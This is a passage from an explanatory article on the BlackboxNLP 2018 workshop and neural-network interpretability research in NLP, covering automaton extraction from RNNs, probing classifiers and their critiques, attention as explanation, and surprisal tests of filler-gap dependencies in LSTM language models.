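# BlackboxNLP 2018: the first workshop on analyzing and interpreting neural networks for language

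## The workshop, its origins and its three keynote talks

BlackboxNLP was a one-day workshop on finding out what neural networks that process human language represent and compute. It took place in Brussels on 1 November 2018 alongside EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing (NLP), the building and study of computer systems that handle human language. The organizers were Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University and Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University. In *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018), they called it the first workshop on the subject in NLP. They wrote that neural networks had made language systems more accurate but typically harder to understand.

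### From written rules to hidden states

The opening speaker, Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University, began his talk, *Trying to Understand Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Processing* (Goldberg, 2018), with a short history of the field. He divided it into four periods: hand-written rules (until about the 1990s), statistics from collections of text (until about the 2000s), supervised machine learning (until about 2014) and deep learning. He forecast that from 2021 people would write rules again, with help from machine learning, but the field moved to larger networks instead.

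Before deep learning, people decided which facts about a sentence a system could use. A dependency parser, for instance, works out which word in a sentence modifies which. Builders of older parsers supplied a long list of hand-made features that anyone could read, such as the part of speech of a word combined with those of its neighbours. Eliyahu Kiperwasser and Goldberg replaced the list with two vectors, rows of numbers that a neural network computed from the sentence. On a standard English test, their parser attached 93.2% of words correctly, against 93.1% for a strong parser with a large feature set. Researchers no longer had to design the features, but they couldn't read the vectors that replaced them. Many researchers had to learn the new methods quickly, and Goldberg (2016) had written a tutorial for them, *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*.

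Much of the workshop concerned language models, which are trained to predict words from their context, usually the next word from the words before it. A language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Training doesn't use labels for nouns, verbs or subjects, so the model learns whatever grammar it does because grammar helps it predict words.

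A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a text one word at a time. At each step it combines the vector for the current word, $x_t$, with its hidden state, the vector of numbers $h_{t-1}$ that it holds from the step before. In the simplest version

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$, and the function $\tanh$ squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Everything the network retains about a sentence has to fit into $h_t$.

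The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the commonest model at the workshop, is an RNN with a separate memory cell $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new material that could be added to the memory. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at each word. They control, respectively, how much of the old memory stays, how much new material enters and how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. An LSTM can therefore keep a piece of information, such as the subject being plural, unchanged over many words.

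Attention connects distant words more directly. For each word, the network scores the other words, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the other words' vectors. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, relates words this way, without recurrence. In 2018 it had only recently become the leading approach to machine translation, and two of the workshop's submissions examined its internal workings.

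All these equations are public, and researchers can inspect every number in a trained network, but the numbers are hard to interpret because none is labeled with a meaning.

### The research behind the workshop

Much of the workshop's method came from two earlier studies. In 2016 Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Goldberg tested whether LSTMs could predict if an English verb should be singular or plural, which in hard sentences requires finding the verb's subject. In 2017 Yossi Adi and colleagues trained small classifiers to recover properties of a sentence, such as its length, from the vector a network produced for it. Linzen (2018) circulated the call for papers, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, in May and cited both studies as examples of the work the organizers wanted. He also invited researchers to scale up analysis techniques from the neural network research of the 1990s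 and to borrow techniques from neuroscience and computer vision.

This kind of work had been hard to publish. Goldberg told the audience that the main NLP venues had rejected early research on what a vector encodes, and he showed a review by someone who did not understand the motivation and thought the experiments were flawed. He said the topic appeared first at machine learning workshops, then at machine learning conferences, and last at the leading NLP conferences. He asked whether top-tier NLP was too conservative. This is one author's view of his own rejections, but the number of submissions suggests that many people had such work ready by 2018.

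### The day in Brussels

The organizers accepted two kinds of submission, according to the workshop's website, BlackboxNLP (2018). Archival papers reported finished, unpublished research in up to eight pages and went through double-blind review. Extended abstracts of up to two pages could describe work in progress or work already presented outside NLP, and their authors could still publish the work elsewhere. One of these abstracts presented GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks for comparing models.

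The organizers' figures differ slightly. In the proceedings, Linzen and colleagues reported 76 submissions. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, gave 75 and placed the workshop in October, although the proceedings are dated 1 November. The proceedings' introduction lists three keynotes, eight talks and 47 posters, but the programme lists 48 posters. The higher figure matches the table of contents, which has 33 archival papers and 23 extended abstracts, 56 contributions in all. About three quarters of the submissions were therefore accepted.

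Amazon and the Department of Cognitive Science at Johns Hopkins sponsored the workshop. The department also paid for a best-paper award, which went to a study of how a language model tracks subject–verb agreement. Contributed talks lasted twelve minutes, with three for questions, and the posters filled two sessions of about an hour each.

More than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up for the workshop. Two of them later blogged about the conference. One, who worked on information retrieval, remembered several hundred people in the room and put total EMNLP attendance at about 2,500, which would mean roughly a quarter of attendees had signed up. The other, a machine translation researcher, found both the talks and the poster sessions packed. He thought researchers could not fully understand the dominant models, only characterize their behaviour under different conditions, and he saw more hope in models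 with interpretability built in.

Looking back over the submissions, Alishahi and colleagues saw four dominant themes:

- changing the input to a network systematically and measuring the effect on its performance, often with purpose-built datasets;
- testing whether a second model can decode interpretable knowledge, such as parts of speech, from a network's internal representations;
- modifying the architecture so that its state or its output is easier to explain;
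- training networks on simplified or formal languages, whose rules the experimenter knows completely.

### Goldberg: turning a network into an automaton

Goldberg arranged the field around six questions. Four require experiments: what a vector encodes, which linguistic structures an RNN can capture, how a model reaches a decision, and when models fail. For these, he suggested, researchers should treat the model as an "organism" and form and test hypotheses about it, something computer scientists had never learned to do. The other two require mathematics: how much each architecture can represent in principle, and whether one can extract a discrete, readable description from a trained network.

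In his abstract, he had promised to present at least two of three studies, which covered probing sentence vectors, the representational capacity of different RNNs, and extracting automata. According to the slides, he presented the last two and discussed probing only in his survey of the field. The capacity study showed that an LSTM can count without a fixed limit, while a GRU, a simpler gated RNN, cannot. The extraction study is the fullest example in the keynotes of what opening a black box might mean.

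A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It starts in one state, reads a string symbol by symbol, and looks up each next state in a table. It accepts or rejects the string depending on the state in which it ends. Four states are enough, for example, to recognize strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, one for each combination of odd and even. An RNN trained to accept or reject strings works in much the same way, updating its state with each symbol before it accepts or rejects the string, but its states are continuous vectors, and there are far too many to write down.

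Older extraction methods divided the space of hidden states into cells beforehand and treated each cell as one state. With only two intervals per dimension, this space would have $2^{50}$ cells for even the smallest networks studied in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017). Their method, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2018, starts from L\*, an algorithm published in 1987 by Dana Angluin, who also co-authored one of the workshop's talks. L\* constructs an automaton for an unknown language by sending a "teacher" two kinds of query. In a membership query, L\* sends a string and the teacher returns whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, L\* sends a complete automaton and the teacher either approves it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

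Weiss and colleagues used the trained RNN as the teacher. They answered membership queries by running each string through the network. Equivalence queries are harder, because no one can check infinitely many strings, and random checks find few errors once the automaton proposed by L\* is nearly right. So they built a second, rough automaton from the network's hidden states, starting with a single region that covered the whole state space. A program then explored both automata in parallel and looked for conflicts.

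Suppose that two strings, $w_1$ and $w_2$, end in the same region of the rough automaton but in different states of the proposal. L\* always proposes an automaton with no redundant states, so for some continuation $s$ the proposal accepts one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and rejects the other. The rough automaton either accepts both or rejects both. At least one automaton therefore disagrees with the network, and running $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ through the network shows which. If the proposal is wrong on either string, that string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the proposal is right on both, the region was too coarse, and a classifier splits it to separate the two hidden states. Then the comparison starts again.

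Every counterexample found in this way is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string, so the final automaton is never more complicated than the network's behaviour requires. It may be too simple, however, because the two automata can agree and still both fail to capture some of the network's behaviour.

The method worked well on small regular languages, the kind that a finite automaton can recognize. It recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. The group then trained networks on randomly generated automata with ten states and a three-letter alphabet, using hidden states of 50, 100 or 500 numbers. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, even at a length of 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, the older method of fixed cells had not finished after 1,000 seconds and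 often produced more than 60,000 states.

Balanced brackets were harder because no finite automaton can track nesting of unlimited depth. L\* learned to handle one more level from each counterexample, up to a depth of eight, whereas random checking reached at most two levels for a GRU and three for an LSTM. Near the end of the GRU run, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

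The most telling result came from an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognize simple e-mail addresses. It reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the extraction method found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random checking for 400 seconds found no such errors. The extraction never settled on a final automaton. One proposed automaton had 134 states and matched the network hardly better than chance, and Goldberg gave up on the run he showed in Brussels at more than 500 states. He concluded that one can extract an automaton if the network has captured a regular structure, but that in many cases the network has learned something wrong and much more complex than the intended rule.

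That is strong evidence against trusting a perfect test score. The method was still far from explaining language systems, however. The e-mail alphabet has 38 characters, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of words. L\* also handles noise poorly, and a network with complicated behaviour yields an automaton too large to read. Goldberg listed larger alphabets, non-regular languages and real language data as future work. The automaton also describes only which strings the network accepts, so two networks with quite different internal workings could yield the same one.

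### Neubig: building the structure in

Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University proposed designing neural networks that contain the discrete objects linguists use to describe sentences, such as part-of-speech tags, trees and graphs. People can read these objects, and other programs can use them. In the abstract printed by Linzen and colleagues, Neubig proposed treating them as latent variables, which the model has to infer because the data do not always include them.

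One of his examples was a model he had published with Chunting Zhou in 2017 that turns one form of a word into another, such as "played" into "plays". It uses discrete variables for grammatical properties such as part of speech, tense and person, and a separate continuous vector for the lemma, the word apart from its inflection. The model encodes the source word as a vector, then generates the new form from that vector and the tags of the desired form.

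The gain comes with words that nobody has tagged. Here the model has to infer the tags $y$ as well as the vector $z$, and then rebuild the word $x$ from them. Variational models, the family to which this one belongs, are trained to raise a lower bound on the probability of the data:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(y,z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid y,z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y,z\mid x)\,\|\,p(y,z)\big).$$

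The first term rewards guesses $q$ from which the word can be rebuilt. The second penalizes guesses that differ from the model's prior distribution over tags and vectors. A wrong tag tends to make the word harder to rebuild, so even a list of words without tags carries some information about grammar. Neubig's other example, a 2018 model by Pengcheng Yin and colleagues, applies the same idea to whole sentences. Its latent variable is a tree that represents the sentence's meaning.

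Discrete variables are hard to train. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, but a tiny change either leaves a chosen tag the same or flips it to another, so the choice gives no useful gradient. Wu (2022) surveys such models and sorts the remedies into three families. The first substitutes an artificial gradient, the second relaxes the hard choice into a weighted mixture of the options, and the third samples choices and raises the probability of the data over them.

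According to Alishahi and colleagues, the latent variables improved performance in both of Neubig's examples, which counts against the assumption that a readable model must perform worse. The variables' readability depends on labels. Tags on some of the training words help make the "tense" variable represent tense, whereas structure that a network induces without labels need not match linguists' categories. Earlier in 2018, Adina Williams and colleagues had found that the trees from several networks trained without such labels clashed with linguistic intuition and varied from one training run to the next. At the workshop, Phu Mon Htut, Kyunghyun Cho and Samuel Bowman reported a network whose trees came much closer to those of human annotators.

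### Wehbe: one black box to study another

Leila Wehbe, also of Carnegie Mellon, studies how the brain represents language while people read or listen to natural text. Such text varies in many ways at once, so experimenters need a numerical description of every word, and vectors from neural networks are a rich source of these descriptions. In her abstract, Wehbe raised the problem of using one black box, the neural network, to study another, the brain.

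The usual procedure is a regression. A volunteer reads a story in a scanner, which records activity in thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, or voxels. The researcher runs the same story through a language model and takes its vector $x(t)$ for the words at each moment. For each voxel $v$ a linear model then predicts the activity from the vectors of the preceding few seconds,

$$y_v(t) = \sum_d w_{v,d}\cdot x(t-d) + \varepsilon,$$

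where the delays $d$ allow for the slow response of blood flow, $w_{v,d}$ are the fitted weights and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The test comes on a part of the story held back from the fitting. If predicted and recorded activity match there better than chance allows, the vectors carry information that is also reflected in that voxel.

This alone does not show that the brain and the network compute anything in the same way, and the information they share may be uninteresting. Readers' eyes spend longer on long words, so a vector that encodes word length could predict activity in visual areas without any shared understanding of language. Researchers can learn more by adding word length and frequency to the regression and seeing what the vectors still contribute. They can also compare two vectors that differ in one respect, such as a vector for the word alone and one computed after the network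 has read the preceding sentences. If the vector with context predicts better, the activity probably depends on context too. Researchers can also use the brain to learn about the network. If other experiments have established what a region responds to, good prediction there is evidence that the vectors encode something related. Wehbe wrote in the abstract that this approach still allows conclusions about both the brain and the network.

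None of the four dominant themes of the submissions came from neuroscience, her subject, although the call for papers had asked for analysis techniques from that field. Alishahi and colleagues ended their report with the hope that more neuroscientists would join the community.

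## Looking inside networks: probes, attention and explanations of predictions

A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a small model that learns to predict a property of a text from another network's hidden states. The researcher freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, and runs it over a collection of sentences. Each word yields a hidden state $h_i$, to which the researcher attaches a label $y_i$, such as "singular" or "plural". The probe then learns to predict the label from the state. In the simplest case it is linear,

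$$p(y \mid h_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and training sets only $A$ and $b$. What counts is the probe's accuracy on sentences it did not see in training.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) stated in *Under the Hood* that a probe's accuracy well above chance on new sentences is evidence that the network computes or keeps track of the property. But the probe tests only whether the information is present in the network's states. Much of the argument since 2018 has been about whether the network uses that information.

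### Following a subject's number through an LSTM

*Under the Hood*, which won the workshop's best-paper award, came from the University of Amsterdam. The group wanted to know how a language model remembers whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. In "the letter from the neighbours is", a model that went by the nearest noun would predict "are". Linguists call a misleading noun like "neighbours" an attractor. (English is an easy case next to Basque, whose verbs also agree with their objects and which another workshop paper tested.)

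The model was a two-layer LSTM that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained. It gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 78.1% of 41 natural sentences and 70.7% of 369 nonsense variants, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the originals.

The group trained ten probes to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural, one for each hidden state, memory cell and gate (three per layer) in the model's two layers. They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the model had chosen the right verb and on those where it had chosen the wrong one. The table gives mean accuracy over all the words, with chance at 0.50.

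| Component | Lower layer, right verb | Lower layer, wrong verb | Upper layer, right verb | Upper layer, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The upper memory cell carried the clearest information, and it carried much less when the network failed. This contrast is better evidence than the 0.91 alone that the network uses the information, because information it ignored would be less likely to fade in the sentences it gets wrong. However, some sentences may be hard for both the network and the probe.

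The probes did best around the subject and the verb and worse in between, even though the model has to retain the subject's number until it reaches the verb. So the group trained a separate probe at each position from subject to verb and tested every probe at every other position. The probes trained at the subject and at the verb transferred poorly, while those trained on the words between them worked well on one another's positions. If the LSTM stored number in the same way throughout, every probe would have worked at every position. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that it has at least two encodings, a short-lived "surface" form around the subject and a more stable "deep" form that lasts until the verb.

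In the failed sentences, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before any attractor appeared, and it fell below chance after the attractor. Below-chance accuracy on a two-way question suggests that the states now indicated the attractor's number, whereas the paper describes the drop as a loss of information.

### From reading the state to changing it

The group then used the probes to alter the network's course. They stopped the LSTM just after the subject, applied the probes to the hidden states and memory cells of both layers, and compared the predictions with the correct number. They nudged each vector $a$ in the direction that reduced the probe's error $E$:

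$$a' = a - \eta\,\frac{\partial E(a, y)}{\partial a}, \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

Unlike in training, all the weights stayed fixed and only the state changed. With a linear probe and the usual logarithmic error, the gradient is $(p-y)\,w$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, $p$ its predicted probability and $y$ the correct label (0 or 1). The state therefore moves along $w$, and moves further when the probe's error is larger. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

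Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but after the change it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. The probabilities of the other words hardly moved.

A probe alone cannot establish this kind of effect, because it could perfectly recover the subject's number from a hidden state even if no later step used that information. In that case, changing the information would not affect the verb. Here the change improved the choice of verb, so the network does use at least part of what the probe found. The effect also spread to later words and to the gates, which the group had not changed directly.

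The gain of 7.3 points on the original set, though, is only about three more correct sentences out of 41. The nonsense set gives firmer support, with about 18 more correct out of 369, but its sentences are variants of the same 41. The procedure also needs the correct answer in advance, so it is an experiment on the model rather than a way to build a better one.

Later work has found cases where probing and intervention give conflicting results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes one in BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text. Probes on the full hidden state were almost perfectly accurate, and even a probe limited to one direction did better than chance, but edits along the probed directions did not have the selective effect that the probes suggested.

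### The untrained network

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, presented at the same workshop, Zhang and Bowman (2018) reported a result that seemed to pose a problem for probing. They trained LSTMs on four tasks, including language modelling and translation, and probed them for 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with its neighbours and so come close to a full parse. Language models that read in both directions did best. One trained on a million sentences beat translation models trained on five million.

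For comparison, they also probed an untrained LSTM with random weights. The table shows the best layer of each network and a baseline that assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Accuracy (%) | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
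| Most frequent tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

With all the probe data, the untrained network was only 3 and 8 points behind the best trained one. With 1% of the data, it fell 20 and 22 points behind, and below the baseline.

Zhang and Bowman argued that a random LSTM scrambles the words it reads without erasing them, so a probe given enough examples can work out which words are nearby and memorize the tags that go with each combination. They checked this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained networks therefore kept less information about which words were nearby but still supported better tagging, which memorization by the probe cannot explain.

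So the paper defends probing as much as it criticizes it. Later authors sometimes cite only the criticism. Garg (2026), for example, cites the paper in *How High Is 0.6?* only as evidence that probes already reach high accuracy on random networks. This is true only when the probes have plenty of training data.

### Control tasks

A year later, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the worry about memorization with a measure called selectivity. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

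On ELMo, a pretrained LSTM language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on parts of speech may reflect the probe more than ELMo. ELMo's second layer scored only slightly higher than an untrained LSTM on parts of speech, 96.6% against 96.3%, but its selectivity was 31.4 against 20.6, so the probe was relying less on word identity.

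Critics agreed that probes need controls but disputed how control tasks were designed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these tasks look nothing like language because they give each word only one tag, so the best solution is to memorize the tags, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked unselective because it did well on the control task, although other tests in the paper found it the most selective of those compared. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The labels need few bits if the property is easy to read from the states and many if they are random tags that must be memorized, and the researcher doesn't have to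 tune the probe for selectivity first.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, and proposes a test. Apply the same method to $B$ copies of the network with random weights, and compare the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ from the trained network with the scores $T^{(b)}$ from the copies:

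$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, a widely studied Transformer, but did not differ significantly at any layer from probes of 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no such information, since much of it is already in the word vectors that enter the network and survives a pass through random layers. A non-significant result on 1,000 reviews is also weak evidence that training added nothing, especially as the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. In a third experiment, on whether a small language model represents where places are, the final trained layers clearly beat the random ones.

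The paper's deeper criticism also applies to interventions. Suppose two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour, while a colleague who switches off A credits B. They would discover that both matter only if they forced each unit to 1 when the input is 0. The Amsterdam intervention likewise found one route by which number reaches the verb, and there may be others.

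The paper argues that researchers have so far addressed these faults case by case, with remedies that are themselves statistical, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's size. This is its reply to the objection that the faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The reply seems right, and most of the work of 2026 has also kept the probes and examined what their scores mean.

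Garg places each probe score between a floor, what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, what the full input could predict. In one experiment on small Transformers, a change in the data cut a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The new data contained less predictive information, but the network captured about the same share of it as before. Garg also re-examined four influential probing studies of large language models. Some of their claims held up, but the text alone largely accounted for others.

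*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that equally accurate probes can measure different things. Let $T$ be 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and $N$ be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The scores $T$ and $T + 0.5N$ both rank every surgeon above every nurse, but only the second changes with gender. In Klein's experiments, when gender and occupation were correlated in the training data, changing only the gender in a biography moved the scores of equally accurate probes by 9% to 42% of the distance between the two occupations. Training on balanced data removed most of the effect. Klein concludes that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what else it picks up, not that probes are invalid.

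Two of the 2018 organizers, Alishahi and Chrupała, later co-wrote *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), which also addresses the problem of correlated properties. The paper reversed the probe by predicting BERT's hidden states from known features of the text, then removing one set of features at a time. Removing syntactic features made the predictions worse even when the features describing the words themselves remained. BERT's states therefore reflect some syntax beyond the identity of the words, although the word features had a larger effect. Like an ordinary probe, the method cannot show that the model uses either kind of information.

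### Attention as evidence

Attention weights seemed to offer an alternative to probes, because they are already part of the network's computation and connect words to words. In *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, Mareček and Rosa (2018) presented work in progress on deriving sentence trees from a translation model's attention weights and comparing them with linguists' trees. Alessandro Raganato and Jörg Tiedemann, also at the workshop, treated the weights as links of different strengths and extracted the tree with the strongest links. They saw patterns that resembled syntax, but their trees were only about as accurate as a simple baseline.

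The following year, researchers disputed whether attention also explains a model's decisions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them afterwards for a single example proves little, and that one explanation does not rule out another. After the dispute, attention remained a source of hypotheses. A large weight shows where a model draws information from at one step, but showing that the output depends on it requires a further test. The same caution still applies in other fields. Garg cites a 2026 audit of two models of gene activity, in which the apparent biological structure in the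 attention weights added nothing to simple statistics about each gene.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Two workshop papers on text classifiers show how a plausible explanation, which seems reasonable to people, can differ from a faithful one, which describes what caused the model's output.

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied networks that slide a set of filters over a text. Each filter scores every short phrase and passes on only its highest score. Earlier explanations listed these top-scoring phrases as the reasons for a decision, but every filter has one, even in a text with nothing relevant to it. Jacovi and colleagues estimated a threshold for each filter and set all lower scores to zero. In a model of film reviews, this removed roughly 44% of the top scores and slightly raised accuracy, so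 the model had not needed those phrases to classify the reviews.

They also found that a filter can respond to more than one kind of phrase. One filter responded both to praise such as "was super intriguing" and to phrases beginning "go wrong", which in restaurant reviews nearly always follow "can't" or "won't". Others gave lower scores to phrases containing particular words, so that "is surprisingly good" scored 9.42 and "is not good" only 1.7. A list of a filter's top phrases would not show this.

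A common way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and see how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls. Because networks are often confident for no good reason, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, replaced confidence with "conformity". This is the share of training examples belonging to the predicted class, among those whose hidden states are closest to those of the new text. Accuracy stayed about the same. The new method highlighted an average of 3.65 words per film review sentence, compared with 5.79 for the confidence method, and was less likely to treat words like "terribly" in "terribly charismatic" as negative. In 66 positive sentences with "terribly" before a word of praise, the confidence method gave it an average rank of 1.68 among the words counting against a positive verdict, compared with 7.9 for the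 new method.

Wallace and colleagues said that their explanations fitted human perception better, based on examples and counts like these, but they did not ask people to judge the explanations. Even a study with human judges would have measured how plausible the explanations seemed, not how accurately they described the network. Readers take "terribly charismatic" as praise, so an explanation that treats "terribly" as negative looks wrong to them. But the original network became more confident when the word was deleted, so the explanation was accurate, and a more sensible one would have hidden a flaw in the network. The new scores also describe a somewhat different classifier, which decides by nearest neighbours.

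*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites more direct evidence from work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. These maps can still look convincing after researchers randomize the model's weights. Randomizing the weights erases everything the model learned, so a map made afterwards cannot show what it learned, however convincing it looks.

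Wallace and colleagues' most useful explanations were the ones that looked less sensible. In a dataset where models judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the people who wrote the contradictions had used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" unusually often. When "the pets are sleeping on the grass" was paired with a description of two dogs at the edge of the ocean, the method gave nearly all the importance to "sleeping". A person would compare the two scenes, but the model seems to have relied on the writers' habit. Other researchers had already found this flaw in the data, so the evidence for the explanation doesn't depend on its appeal to a reader.

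## Testing networks with chosen sentences and artificial languages

In a behavioural test, researchers infer what a model has learned from its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. The choice of inputs matters because, on ordinary text, a shortcut like the one with "sleeping" usually gives the same answer as the correct rule. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have the same difficulty with human readers, so they write sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and compare how long people take to read them. With a language model, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to the words.

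### Connecting a word to a gap

In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the verb "devoured" needs an object, but none follows it. Linguists call the empty place a gap and the word "what", which stands for the thing eaten, its filler. The sentence becomes ungrammatical if "what" is changed to "that", or if "what" stays and "a gazelle" is added after "devoured". To handle such sentences correctly, a model has to connect "what" to the absence of an object after the verb.

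Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, measured this with surprisal, which is high when a word is improbable:

$$S(x_i) = -\log_2 p(x_i \mid h_{i-1}).$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. In people, higher surprisal goes with slower reading. The group wrote each test sentence in four versions:

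| | Object present | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "that" | (a) I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | (c) wrong: I know that the lion devoured at sunrise |
| "what" | (b) wrong: I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | (d) I know what the lion devoured at sunrise |

They then computed

$$\big(S(b)-S(a)\big)-\big(S(d)-S(c)\big).$$

The first difference is the surprisal that "what" adds when the object is present. The second is negative if "what" makes a gap less surprising, so a model that connects "what" with the gap should get a positive score. Each difference compares sentences with the same later words, so rare words don't distort it.

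The group tested two existing LSTMs, a large one from Google and the smaller Gulordava model from *Under the Hood*. Both scored clearly above zero for gaps in three grammatical positions, and adding up to twelve words between filler and gap made little difference. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored exactly zero.

Some parts of a sentence cannot contain a gap, and linguists call them islands. "I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured at the party" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside a clause that begins with "whether". Wilcox and colleagues counted an island as learned if the score was significantly lower there than in a permitted position. Both models met this criterion for gaps inside clauses such as "after the librarian placed", and for most gaps inside relative clauses. The Google model also met it for "whether" clauses, but the smaller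 model's score had partly dropped in "that" clauses too, where gaps are allowed. Neither model learned that a gap can follow "the painting by" when the painting is the object of the sentence but not when it is the subject. The Google model allowed the gap in both positions, and the smaller one treated both as islands.

A lower score might only mean that a model loses all earlier expectations inside a complicated clause. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) tested this by checking whether expectations about gender carried over into islands. Some did, so the models were specifically blocking gaps. However, they did not recognize islands in which a whole clause serves as the subject.

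Wilcox and colleagues took their results as evidence that learners don't need a built-in bias towards hierarchical structure, but conceded that the models were trained on far more text than a child hears. Work on Transformers has not settled whether learners need such a bias. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) reports that Transformers predict words better than LSTMs but do about as well on tests of grammar when both are trained on equal amounts of text. The paper still used the Gulordava LSTM, partly because its training text is known. The models of 2026 are trained on so much more text that their fluency is weak evidence about how children learn, and the open question is what a network can learn from as much language as a child hears.

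### "Any" and negation

English allows "Bill did not buy any books" but not "Bill did buy any books". "Any" usually needs a negation or something like it, such as a question, and linguists have no complete theory of what qualifies. Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, took sentences with "any" from Google Books, removed the negation, and compared the probabilities the Gulordava model gave before and after the change.

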